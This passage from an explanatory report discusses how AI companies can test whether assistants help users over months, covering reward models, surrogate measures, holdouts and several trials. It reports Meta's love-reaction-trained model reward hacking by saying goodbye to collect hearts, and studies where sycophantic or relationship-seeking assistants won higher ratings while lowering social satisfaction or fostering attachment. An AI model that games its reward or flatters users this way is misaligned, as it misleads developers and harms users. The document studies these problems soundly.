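Larger experiments are the simplest way to reduce this bias. Bibaut and colleagues used 96 comparisons at Netflix to estimate the slope between effects on a short-term and a long-term measure. The slope was about 50% steeper when they kept only a million users from each experiment than with 15 million. A company with fewer users can estimate the noise shared by the two measures and subtract it, which removed about 63% of the bias at Netflix.

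Larger experiments don't help if the fast measurement is a poor guide to the later outcome. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) simulated a company that used an imperfect fast measurement to judge changes with no effect on the outcome that mattered. The company approved more of these changes as its experiments grew. More data make it easier to detect a real rise in the reward score, including one that brings users no benefit.

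Experiment splitting removes the shared noise without more users. The company divides each version's users at random into two halves, then takes the average reward score from one half and the average attainment from the other. Both halves used the same version, so they share its true effect. But unusually many motivated users in the first half can't raise attainment in the second. The company can also swap the halves and average the two results.

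Splitting makes each average noisier, because it comes from half as many people. Provenzano used splitting to compare 69 fast measurements with profit and corrected the results for noise. For 16 of them, the estimated correlation was above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation, so he used the estimates only to rank the measurements. At Netflix, Chou split 15 experiments with roughly 1 to 25 million people in each group. The slope between clicks and later viewing hardly changed, so shared noise had had little effect on it.

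Provenzano also found that removing the shared noise can be a mistake when a company is choosing among several fast measurements. Suppose the true effects of measurement A have a covariance of 1.0 with the late outcome, and those of B 0.8. Shared noise adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B, so the observed values are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the shared noise gives the right values but narrows the gap between A and B from 0.8 to 0.2, while the uncertainty from having few experiments stays the same. The company would then need 16 times as many experiments to rank A above B as reliably. In simulations based on his data, the uncorrected method ordered 82% of pairs of measurements correctly, compared with 64% for the correction that removed the most noise.

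That advantage depends on the same measurements having the strongest link both across people and across experiments. This was broadly true in Provenzano's data, but assuming it for reward models is risky because training can raise the score in ways that never occurred in the old data. A company that wants to know whether its reward model works at all still has to remove the shared noise.

A reward model also allows a simpler remedy, because it can score replies that no user has read. The company can have every version of the assistant answer the same 10,000 stored prompts and average each version's scores. Live users then supply only the late outcomes, so a group with unusually motivated members can't raise both its version's average score and its average outcome.

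Fixed prompts also avoid a problem described in *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026). In its invented example, two models draft emails, and each succeeds with 90% of routine requests. Users who get an excellent draft then trust the model with a difficult email, and the better model writes excellent drafts more often. It succeeds with 70% of difficult emails, against 30% for the weaker model. But because it receives difficult requests far more often, its overall success rate over two requests is 81%, compared with 87% for the weaker model. Average reward scores from live conversations could be lower for a better version for the same reason.

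Fixed prompts have a drawback: they leave out how a version changes what people ask for, which may be part of how it helps them over 90 days. Li shows that the two kinds of comparison must agree if the gap between the models on the same prompts is large enough relative to the shift in what users ask and to how unevenly the new model performs across tasks. A company can estimate all three from old conversations before deciding which kind of score to trust.

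### Testing a surrogate takes less than learning one

Sigerson and colleagues report that many organisations have run too few relevant long experiments to learn a surrogate from experiments alone. A company needs at least as many experiments as the surrogate has components, and usually many more because the effects are small. The surrogate index in the earlier example had two components, days worked and progress on day 14. A reward model built from a language model has billions of adjustable settings, so no company could fit one to the average outcomes of its assistant's versions.

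The workshop's participants broadly agreed that even a few long experiments are valuable for testing an existing surrogate. Five versions are almost useless for estimating a correlation, as the table above shows, but a company can instead test the reward model's choices between versions. For each past comparison between two versions, it notes which one the reward model preferred and how much better or worse that version's users did after 90 days. It then averages these gains and losses.

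With five comparisons and 6,280 answers per version, the standard error of that average is 0.2 points, so the company would have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of about 0.56 points from following the reward model. This result applies to those five changes, and five successes are only modest evidence about a sixth. A clear failure is more informative, since one large experiment in which scores rise and outcomes fall shows that the reward model can't be trusted for changes of that kind.

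Here too, the data used to make a decision and the data used to measure its result must come from different people. When Provenzano used the same customers for both, the apparent benefit of following the uncorrected choice of measurement more than doubled, from 0.249 to 0.562. Scoring fixed prompts avoids this problem without splitting the users into two groups.

The choice of experiments also matters. Teams usually stop an experiment early if its effects are very good or very bad, so the long ones mostly cover changes with moderate effects. The participants also warned against using a surrogate found with one kind of change to judge another kind. One gave the example of a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, then starts sending notifications every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before.

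### Meta's love reactions

Meta trained an assistant on a signal that it had linked to a later outcome only by comparing users with one another. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the project. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, which Meta calls a love reaction, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers wanted a signal of lasting satisfaction, so they checked which reactions predicted retention, meaning that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. They adjusted for how many prompts people sent on the first day and how often they generated images. Love reactions had the strongest positive link with retention, ahead of thumbs-up, while thumbs-down had a negative one.

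The adjustments probably don't remove all the differences between users. People who enjoy chatting with software may give more hearts and come back more often, whatever the replies are like. Retention is also a doubtful measure of benefit, since someone who got what they needed may have no reason to return.

Such evidence is common in the industry. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), on recommendations at Pinterest, supports a measure called "successful sessions" partly by its correlation with retention, which was significant at p < .01. With a million users, even a correlation of 0.003 would be significant at that level.

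Han and colleagues then trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart, to predict whether a reply would get one. They tested it on ten earlier versions of the assistant. Each version's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live A/B tests (95% confidence interval roughly 0.80 to 0.99), far above the 0.63 needed for significance. The reward model therefore predicted hearts very well, but hearts are a fast signal. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model.

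They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The weights on the helpfulness and safety rewards were the same for all three, and only the weight on the love reward differed.

| Weight on love | Change in love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. Training achieved this by making the assistant more cheerful, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Its helpfulness score, from a separate reward model trained on expert raters' choices, fell by 16%.

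The version with the highest weight also showed clear reward hacking, earning the reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is measured. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The assistant learned to say goodbye when a user's message was unclear, sometimes in consecutive replies. Both love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues preferred the version with a weight of 0.1, which showed no obvious hacking.

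Their A/B test measured love reactions, so it doesn't show whether the versions that got more of them also made people more likely to return. But the design is well suited to that question because the three versions differ only in how strongly training optimized for one reward, so a difference in late outcomes would be an effect of that training. If about half of new users normally return in the second week, detecting a change of one percentage point would take about 39,000 new users per version and a two-week wait.

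## Choosing between model versions by late outcomes

To select by late outcomes, a company randomly assigns users to different model versions and keeps the version whose users did best after 90 days. It can compare several versions at once, such as Meta's three.

### Choosing without a significant result

A comparison with 1,000 answers per version has only a 20% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 SD, but the better version has the higher average 87% of the time. If the company has no other reason to prefer either version, and switching has no drawbacks, it should release the one with the higher average. A company that kept the older version until a newer one proved significantly better would miss four out of five improvements of this size.

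Significance tests protect against claiming a difference where there is none. That matters in a scientific paper, but a company has to release one version or the other, and if the two are equally good, users lose nothing whichever it picks. Users lose most when the company picks a much worse version, but even a small trial usually identifies the better version when the difference is large.

Suppose the company builds eight versions, whose true effects on goal attainment vary with a standard deviation of 0.03 SD, or 0.75 points on the 100-point scale. It collects n answers for each. Chance then adds an error to each version's average, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For 1,000 answers this is 0.032 SD, slightly more than the real differences between versions. The measured averages therefore have a standard deviation of

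√(0.03² + 1/n) = √(0.0009 + 0.001) = 0.0436 SD

The highest of eight random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will appear to be 1.42 × 0.0436 = 0.062 SD better than the average version.

The reliability of the averages is 0.0009 / 0.0019 = 0.47. If the true effects and the errors both follow bell curves, then on average 47% of a version's measured lead is real. The winner's expected true lead over the average version is therefore 0.47 × 0.062 = 0.029 SD, or 0.74 points.

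| Answers per version | Reliability | Winner appears better by (SD) | Winner is better by (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.18 | 0.100 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.062 | 0.029 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.041 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.043 | 0.043 |

With 1,000 answers per version, the winner would be significantly better than the runner-up in fewer than 2% of such trials. Picking the winner would still give more than two thirds of the gain possible with perfect measurement. Ten times as many answers would increase the true gain by only 38%.

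A company with a limited number of participants can gain more by testing more versions than by measuring each one more precisely. If it can collect 8,000 answers in total, the expected gain is 0.015 SD with two versions, 0.029 with eight and 0.030 with 16. With 32 versions the gain falls to 0.027 because each version's average is noisier. This assumes that the extra versions cost little to build and differ from each other as much as the first few did.

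### The winner's curse

The gap between the last two columns of the table is known as the winner's curse. The top-scoring version is usually both better than average and lucky in the users it got, and that luck won't carry over to the next users. Each average is a fair estimate for its own version, but the highest of the eight is too high. A company that announced a gain of 0.062 SD in this example would be claiming more than twice the real improvement.

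Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate this error from the loss caused by picking the wrong version. That loss, which they call regret, is the true quality of the best version minus that of the chosen one. In the example it averages about a third of a point. Regret depends only on which version the company picks, so an inflated estimate of the winner's quality doesn't by itself harm users.

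This affects how the company should analyse its data. It could pick the winner using half of each version's users and estimate the gain from the other half, which would give an unbiased estimate. But the choice would then rest on 500 answers per version, and the true gain would fall from 0.029 to 0.024 SD. If the aim is to help users, it is better to pick with all the data and correct the estimate afterwards. The correction shrinks the measured result towards the average of all the candidates:

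corrected gain = average gain + reliability × (measured gain − average gain)

Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, has used this correction on a real series of choices. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes eight rounds of changes to Ash's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its replies. In each round, AI agents analysed recent conversations and drafted new prompts. Clinical experts reviewed the drafts, and the company then tested one to three of them alongside the current prompt for about 48 hours. It adopted the prompt with the largest gain in next-day retention, the share of users who came back the following day, as long as safety violations and sycophancy had not worsened. In the fourth round, a prompt for briefer replies had acceptable retention, but the company rejected it because 13.8% of its messages were sycophantic, compared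 with 2.7% for the current prompt.

Seven of the eight rounds produced a new prompt, but only two of those seven gains were significant. The measured gains compound to a 29.4% increase in retention. To correct this figure, Zhu and colleagues used all 19 candidate prompts, including the rejected ones, to estimate that the average candidate raised retention by 1.02% and that true effects had a standard deviation of 1.88 percentage points. The typical standard error was 3.05 points. The first winner had a measured gain of 5.91% with a standard error of 5.00 points, so its reliability was 0.12 and its corrected gain was 1.6%. The corrected gain for all eight rounds together was 13.2%, less than half the original figure.

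The 95% interval for this total, 4.4% to 22.7%, is probably too narrow. It treats the average candidate's gain of 1.02% as known, but that average comes from 19 noisy results and has a standard error of about 0.8 points. More than half of the corrected total comes from this average, so allowing for its uncertainty would bring the lower end of the interval close to zero. Three of the four researchers also work for Slingshot. Still, a series of individually inconclusive choices probably added up to a real improvement in retention.

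Choosing prompts by retention may not improve anybody's mental health. Zhu and colleagues chose retention partly because the software records it automatically, and they cite research in which people who used Ash more had larger improvements in depression. But that research compared users with each other, so it doesn't show that a prompt that brings people back will also help them get better. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that lasting effects on mental health appear too slowly for the company to test each change against them. Eight rounds of testing took 16 days at 48 hours each, but would take about two years at 90 days each.

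### When the current version deserves an advantage

The eight versions in the example start as equals. Berman and colleagues contrast this with a champion-challenger test, in which the current version is already well tuned and most new ones don't improve on it. In such a test, a new version's small measured lead is more likely to be luck.

The company can use the correction formula to decide how large a measured lead to require before switching versions. Suppose past challengers were truly 0.5 points worse than the current version on average, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. With 1,000 answers per version, the standard error of the difference is 1.12 points and the reliability is 0.31. A challenger with a measured lead of 1 point then has a corrected lead of −0.5 + 0.31 × 1.5 = −0.03 points, so the company should keep the current version. It should switch only if the measured lead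 exceeds about 1.1 points.

That is still only half of the 2.2 points needed for significance. If switching is expensive or unsettles users, the company can require a corrected lead large enough to outweigh those drawbacks. The threshold in an ordinary significance test doesn't depend on those drawbacks or on how past challengers have done.

### Five versions for four weeks

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that compared several versions of one assistant over a longer period, to learn what happens when an assistant behaves more like a friend. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran the trial. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that software adds to a model's internal activity as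 it processes text, to make Llama-3.1-70B warmer, more humorous, and more inclined to express feelings or claim experiences of its own.

Adding the whole vector produced the most relationship-seeking version, and subtracting it produced the coldest and most formal one. The other three versions had half the vector added, half subtracted, or no vector. The vector had an advantage over written instructions because participants couldn't easily prompt the model to drop its assigned style.

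The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults and randomly assigned them to the five versions, about 400 to each. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal and emotional topics or about government policy. After each conversation they rated the assistant on scales from 0 to 100. They also answered questions about attachment every week, and about their mental health and social lives at the start and end. Of those who had at least one conversation, 91% completed the final session.

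For their main comparisons, the researchers pooled the two relationship-seeking versions and compared them with the two relationship-avoiding ones:

| Measure | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Versions favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging, session 1 | +11 points | Relationship-seeking |
| Engaging, session 20 | +4 points | Relationship-seeking |
| Helpful, whole month | +0.2 points (−1.9 to 2.3) | Neither |
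| Sadness when the week's conversations end | +6.0 points | Depends on whether the company wants attachment |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) | Neither |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) | Relationship-seeking, very weakly |

The relationship-seeking versions were rated more engaging at first, but their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session while those of the colder versions rose by 0.19. If both trends had continued at that pace, the remaining gap would have closed after about 12 more sessions, or two and a half weeks. But the trial ended before then, and such trends often level off.

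Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used to train assistants overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behavior. The ratings support this, but a company choosing on engagingness alone would have made the same choice in week four as on the first day. The version with half the vector added scored highest over the month, ahead of the one with the whole vector. The later ratings matter more if relationship-seeking has other drawbacks. For example, adding more of the vector made the model more sycophantic in the researchers' tests. A company might accept more sycophancy for a lead of 11 points but not for a lead of 4.

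Attachment was also highest at the half-strength setting. People who used relationship-seeking versions were sadder when the week's conversations ended and more inclined to look for AI companionship in the future. A company that wanted loyal customers would therefore choose the half-strength version, while one that wanted to avoid dependence would have good reason to reject it.

The researchers also looked for people who became sadder about parting from the assistant even as they enjoyed it less. They estimate that one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The pattern is based on the direction in which someone's ratings changed, so even very small changes can count, and it is not a diagnosis of addiction.

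The trial's health results give little basis for choosing between versions. A choice doesn't require a statistically significant difference, so a company that cared only about social health should lean towards the relationship-seeking versions, which scored 0.04 SD better. Shrinkage would reduce that advantage, and the signs of dependence could easily outweigh it. For emotional health, the interval rules out an effect much above 0.05 SD in either direction, but a benefit or harm of 0.03 SD, the spread assumed in the example with eight versions, would fit the results.

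These intervals are about half as wide as the two-group formula would give for groups of this size, probably because the researchers adjusted for each person's health at the start. The researchers could also detect a small effect of the topic. People assigned to emotional conversations ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than those who discussed policy.

Four weeks is short for a late outcome. Somebody who grows closer to an assistant in the first month might see less of their friends over the next six months, or might stop using the assistant. The participants were also paid to come back, whereas ordinary users who found the colder versions dull at first might have left before they came to like them.

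### Netflix's 200 tests

A company that waits for late results gives up the chance to try something else in the meantime. Waiting is worthwhile only if those results would often change its decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined how often they would at Netflix, using tests of the algorithms that personalise what subscribers see.

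The 200 tests compared 1,098 changes, each with a control group. The late outcome was a daily measure averaged over the first 63 days. The researchers predicted this average from the first 14 daily values, using a simple linear formula fitted either to the same users' earlier behavior or to data from a similar test. They then checked whether the 14-day prediction and the 63-day result led to the same verdict (significantly positive, significantly negative or neither).

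The verdicts agreed about 95% of the time, but this is less impressive than it sounds because most changes had no detectable effect. About 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so a rule that immediately declared every change a failure would have agreed with the late verdict about 79% of the time, even though it would never have improved the product.

The published percentages don't quite fit together either. About 86.5% of the 14-day predictions were not significant. If one method found no significant effect for 86.5% of the changes and the other found none for 79%, the two must have disagreed about at least 7.5% of the changes, so they could not have agreed on more than 92.5%. Rounding may explain part of the gap, or the researchers may have averaged the figures in different ways.

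Precision and recall are more useful here because they concern the changes that Netflix would launch, those with a significant positive result. Precision was the share of launches based on the 14-day prediction that Netflix would also have made based on the 63-day result, and it was 79%. Recall was the share of launches based on the 63-day result that Netflix would also have made based on the prediction, and it was 65%. So for every 100 launches based on 63-day results, Netflix would have made about 82 based on predictions, of which 65 would have been the same. None of the other 17 or so had a significantly negative result at 63 days.

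The 63-day result is itself a noisy standard. If a test has an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, a second, identical test would miss that improvement one time in five, so even a perfect prediction could not achieve 100% recall. But the prediction also has an advantage, because it shares some noise with the 63-day result. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average and come from the same people.

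### Many short tests or a few long ones

Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix should accept the missed launches in exchange for speed. Running tests for two weeks instead of two months could increase its testing capacity by up to 300%. With 65% recall, Netflix would need only about 1.5 times as many tests (1 / 0.65) to find the same number of good changes. They assume that additional tests cost little, that the extra ideas are as good as the existing ones, and that the benefits of separate changes add up.

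This is a strong argument for Netflix, even if Netflix could use only part of the extra capacity. The argument is weaker for an assistant company that studies people from their first conversation. Netflix can move the same subscribers from one test to the next, but someone who has used the assistant for two weeks is no longer a new user. A shorter test gives the company an earlier result but no more new users.

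Suppose the company can collect 32,000 answers a year. With four 90-day rounds of eight versions, each with 1,000 answers, it gains 0.029 SD per round. If every winner becomes the starting point for the next eight versions, and they vary as much as the last eight, the total for the year is about 0.12 SD, or 2.9 points. (These calculations leave out the time spent on enrolment and building new versions.)

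With two-week rounds, the company can run 26 a year, but each version gets only 154 answers. Assume that the early measurement is as noisy as the late one and varies as much between versions. The company then improves the *early* outcome by 0.39 SD over the year, or 9.7 points on the same scale. The improvement in the late outcome is this figure multiplied by the correlation, across versions, between early and late effects:

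| Correlation between early and late effects | Change in the late outcome after 26 two-week rounds | After four 90-day rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +7.7 points | +2.9 points |
| 0.3 | +2.9 points | +2.9 points |
| 0 | 0 | +2.9 points |
| −0.2 | −1.9 points | +2.9 points |

The short rounds do better if the correlation is above 0.3, but they require 208 new versions a year instead of 32. If the company can build only 32 and tests them two at a time in 16 short rounds, the correlation has to exceed 0.63. A negative correlation also does more harm with frequent rounds, because the company keeps building on choices that made users slightly worse off.

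As with Spotify's podcasts, the early data at Netflix were part of the late outcome. An assistant company would have similar data if it asked users about progress towards the same goal on day 14 and day 90. Progress by day 14 usually counts towards the final result, so a fairly high correlation between day-14 and day-90 results across versions is plausible.

An early lead gives much less reason to expect a later one when the early and late measurements differ in kind. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking versions clearly led in engagingness after one conversation but had no advantage in helpfulness and no detectable effect on emotional health.

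Chou's more general calculation supports the same distinction. A company should run more, smaller tests when the fast measurement is good, and fewer, larger ones when it is poor. Chou also calculated how much weight Netflix should give to clicks, a sensitive early step, and to plays, the outcome it cared about more. With fewer than about two million people per group, the best rule relied entirely on clicks. At five million per group, it gave plays 48% of the weight, and at 25 million, about 90%.

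Having only a few thousand people per version may not be enough reason for an assistant company to rely on fast measurements too. The weights also depend on how closely the effects on the two measurements correspond, and for clicks and plays they corresponded closely across 15 tests. Netflix could also see both results by the end of each test, so using plays didn't require a longer wait.

Checking this correlation takes as long for other early measurements as it does for reward models. The company would need about 85 versions to reliably tell a correlation of 0.3 from zero, which would take more than two and a half years at eight versions every 90 days. Until then, it has to choose between short and long rounds based largely on whether the early measurement is part of the late outcome, like progress on the same goal, or something different, like enjoyment of the conversation.

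## Auditing released models with long-run holdouts and trials

A new version of a model can do better than the old one in a test and still harm people. The old version may have been harmful too, the gain may fade after the test ends, or something nobody measured may get worse. An auditor checks whether a released model does lasting harm or fails to help, regardless of how it ranks against other versions the company could have released. The auditor needs to compare users with people who don't have the model, but soon after a release nearly every user has it.

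### Keeping some users on the old version

A long-run holdout sets such a group aside in advance. In the example of the assistant for personal goals, the company would proceed as follows:

1. Before the release, it picks a small share of users at random.
2. These users keep the older version while everyone else moves to the newer one.
3. After 90 days, it sends the same survey on the same day to the holdout group and to a random sample of everyone else.
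4. It compares the two averages, counting everybody it assigned to each group, including people who no longer use the assistant. Otherwise a version that drove unhappy users away would look good because only the contented ones remained.
5. It moves the holdout group to the current version, or extends the holdout if later effects matter.

Online platforms already use long-run holdouts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies set 6- to 12-month goals for teams and measure progress against a group that did not receive the new features. Twitter began keeping some users on a chronological feed in 2016, and a 2022 paper found that these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than others. No developer of AI assistants appears to have published results from such a holdout.

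An audit looks only for a drop, so the company can use a one-sided test, which requires a difference of 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. The number of answers needed per group to detect a drop of 0.05 SD is then

n = 2(1.645 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 4,950

or about 8,250 people per group if 60% respond.

The company can make the holdout smaller by surveying more users of the released version, who are plentiful. If 27,200 of them answer, it needs only 2,720 answers from the holdout for the same precision. It needs at least about 2,470 answers from the holdout however many other users it surveys.

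People in the holdout miss any improvement the newer version brings. If that improvement is 1.25 points per person, a holdout of 4,530 people loses as much progress as 57 people going from nothing to complete success. This is a small loss if the release affects a million others, but a company that had just replaced a dangerously flattering model could hardly justify leaving thousands of people on it to measure the harm. A holdout also requires the company to keep the old model running. According to Sigerson and colleagues, this engineering work is one reason platforms usually reserve long holdouts for their most important changes.

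If the audit finds no significant drop, the company still has to work out how large a drop is consistent with the data. If the two versions are equally good, 4,950 answers per group give it an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of 0.05 SD. With 500 per group, it could typically rule out only drops larger than 0.10 SD, or 2.6 points.

### When the assistant changes during the audit

The holdout group's version stays the same, but the company will probably keep updating everyone else's. Suppose it releases new versions in January, March and April. If other users are 1.25 points behind the holdout group at the end of April, any of the three versions could have caused the gap. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for long experiments, because the result measures the effect of a sequence of changes, while the company wants to know about its current version. Twitter's holdout had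 the same limitation, since by 2022 it compared the holdout group with users of that year's ranking system, not the one introduced in 2016.

The company could start another holdout at each release, for example by keeping some users on the January version when the March version comes out. It could then compare each version with the one before it. But by April it would be running four models at once and would need thousands of answers for each.

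Measuring all the changes together is partly an advantage for an audit. Suppose each of four updates lowers goal attainment by 0.0125 SD. Detecting one such drop would take about 79,100 answers per group, so the company would probably miss all four when testing each update before release. The combined drop is 0.05 SD, which the company can detect with 4,950 answers per group.

A holdout also avoids the winner's curse, because the company doesn't use the holdout group's results to choose between versions. If Slingshot AI had left enough users on its first prompt through all eight rounds of changes, it could have measured the total gain in retention directly instead of correcting an inflated estimate.

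### Early gains that turned into losses

Holdouts and other long experiments have caught changes whose early effects were misleading. Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases involving ranking, and Sigerson and colleagues add one about notifications.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality filters from a random group's feed | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Less activity than other users after two years |
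| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout group's after three months |
| Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent above the control group's after a year |

In the first case, the most important filters had pushed down clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show ads. Without these filters, people found more to click on in the first month. They presumably came to expect less from the feed as more of those clicks disappointed them. If Facebook had ended the test after a month, it would have concluded that its quality filters reduced activity.

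The evidence for these cases is thin. It comes from an internal Facebook document, two books and a company blog post, and the workshop papers give no figure for the size of any of the later effects. The late outcomes in all three cases were also measures of activity. A fall in activity after two years is bad for Facebook but doesn't show that users were worse off. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom affect satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect, so a company auditing those outcomes needs an unusually large holdout.

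### How often early and late effects disagree

Most participants in the 2026 workshop thought such reversals were rare. Sigerson and colleagues write that published work probably exaggerates how common they are, because a reversal makes a more interesting story. They cite a Microsoft team that looked for experiments where a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, but found none. Effects do often change in size. When Pinterest added notification badges to its app, the number of daily users rose by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run.

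The Microsoft finding is weaker than it sounds, because a reversal counts only if both the early and the later result are significant. Suppose a change helps at first and harms later. If each measurement has an 80% chance of detecting its effect, and the errors are independent, the company will see a significant reversal 64% of the time. If each has a 20% chance, that falls to 4%. The participants also agreed that systematic public evidence is scarce, because long experiments are expensive.

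Reversals can be rare overall but common for some kinds of change. The participants named three: changes to the quality or relevance of content, aggressive attempts to make money from players of online games, and some pricing experiments. An AI company would need to work out whether making an assistant warmer, more flattering or more talkative is similar to any of these.

Flattery, like clickbait, is attractive immediately and can disappoint later. Vague answers may resemble poor search results. When Microsoft deliberately worsened Bing's search results, people worked harder to reword their searches, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. An assistant that took five messages to answer a simple question might also appear popular for a while.

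But usage falls only if people notice the problem. Someone who opens a clickbait article finds out within seconds that it is empty. If an assistant praises a weak business plan and the business later fails, the user may blame the economy and keep using the assistant. In the steering-vector trial by Kirk and colleagues, the friendlier versions were more engaging at first, and their lead shrank over the month but did not reverse.

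The workshop's view is only partly reassuring, because it mostly concerns whether the same measurement, such as time spent, changes direction. An assistant could also keep its high ratings and heavy use for years while something else in its users' lives gets worse, so auditors need to ask about those lives to find out.

### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, asked people about their relationships as well as about the assistant. They randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to four groups. Three groups had 12 conversations with a version of GPT-4o over three weeks, and the fourth had no AI. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned the user's reasoning.

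Language models tend to flatter even when not told to, so the researchers used the model a second time to remove validating phrases from the neutral version's replies. They chose topics on which agreement could be harmful, such as wanting to end a friendship or neglecting sleep.

The analysis covered 1,364 people. The table compares the sycophantic version with the neutral one:

| Outcome | Difference (SD) | Significant? |
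|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to friends and family | +0.19 | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |

On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with social interactions was 5.51 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The researchers suggest that an assistant that makes people feel understood without any effort raises the standard by which they judge their friends. Consistent with this, people in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group.

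Satisfaction was a planned exploratory outcome, not one of the trial's four main outcomes. With about 340 people per group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.35 SD, so the effect could be much smaller than the estimate. The trial could also have missed a decline of 0.1 SD in time spent with others. The group without AI answered only the first and last surveys, so it has no weekly satisfaction scores for comparison. The trial is evidence that a flattering assistant is worse for people's social satisfaction than a neutral one, but it doesn't show whether either is worse than no assistant.

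Users' ratings did not reveal this. Throughout the three weeks, people found the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one, felt better after using it, and felt increasingly understood by it. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6% chose to keep using the sycophantic one. A company that asked for the same ratings after 90 days might have seen the same preference, because waiting doesn't help if users are asked only about the product.

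Outside researchers can avoid the problem of a changing assistant by paying developers for access to a fixed version. Ibrahim and colleagues used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o for experiments that began in January 2026. They knew exactly which model they were testing, but it was already more than a year old.

### Four weeks of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They studied loneliness, time spent socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive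 use.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after adjusting for time spent chatting. This adjustment undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because the voices led people to chat for longer. People who typed averaged 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 6.16 for those with the expressive voice. At six minutes a day, the adjustment therefore compares people who were keener than most of the typing group with typical users of the expressive voice. In the revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

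This doesn't establish that the conditions were equally good for people. With about 327 people for each way of chatting, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones.

The clearest pattern was that people who chose to use ChatGPT more ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for how they were at the start. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and chat more, and adjusting for survey answers from before the trial can't correct for that. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to change people's use at random, as Allcott and colleagues did by paying people to stay off Facebook.

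The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, people became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. So a developer can use the trial to compare voices and topics, but an auditor can't use it to determine whether people would be better off without ChatGPT.

### Advice that people follow

An audit checks whether a model helps people as well as whether it harms them. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested for lasting benefits in a trial at the UK AI Security Institute. They had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine groups got advice about health, careers or relationships, and the assistant's instructions and information about the user varied between these groups. The control group chatted about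 hobbies.

About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later. In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the assistant's advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group, whose conversations about hobbies sometimes included advice too. Yet wellbeing was no higher in the advice groups than in the control group.

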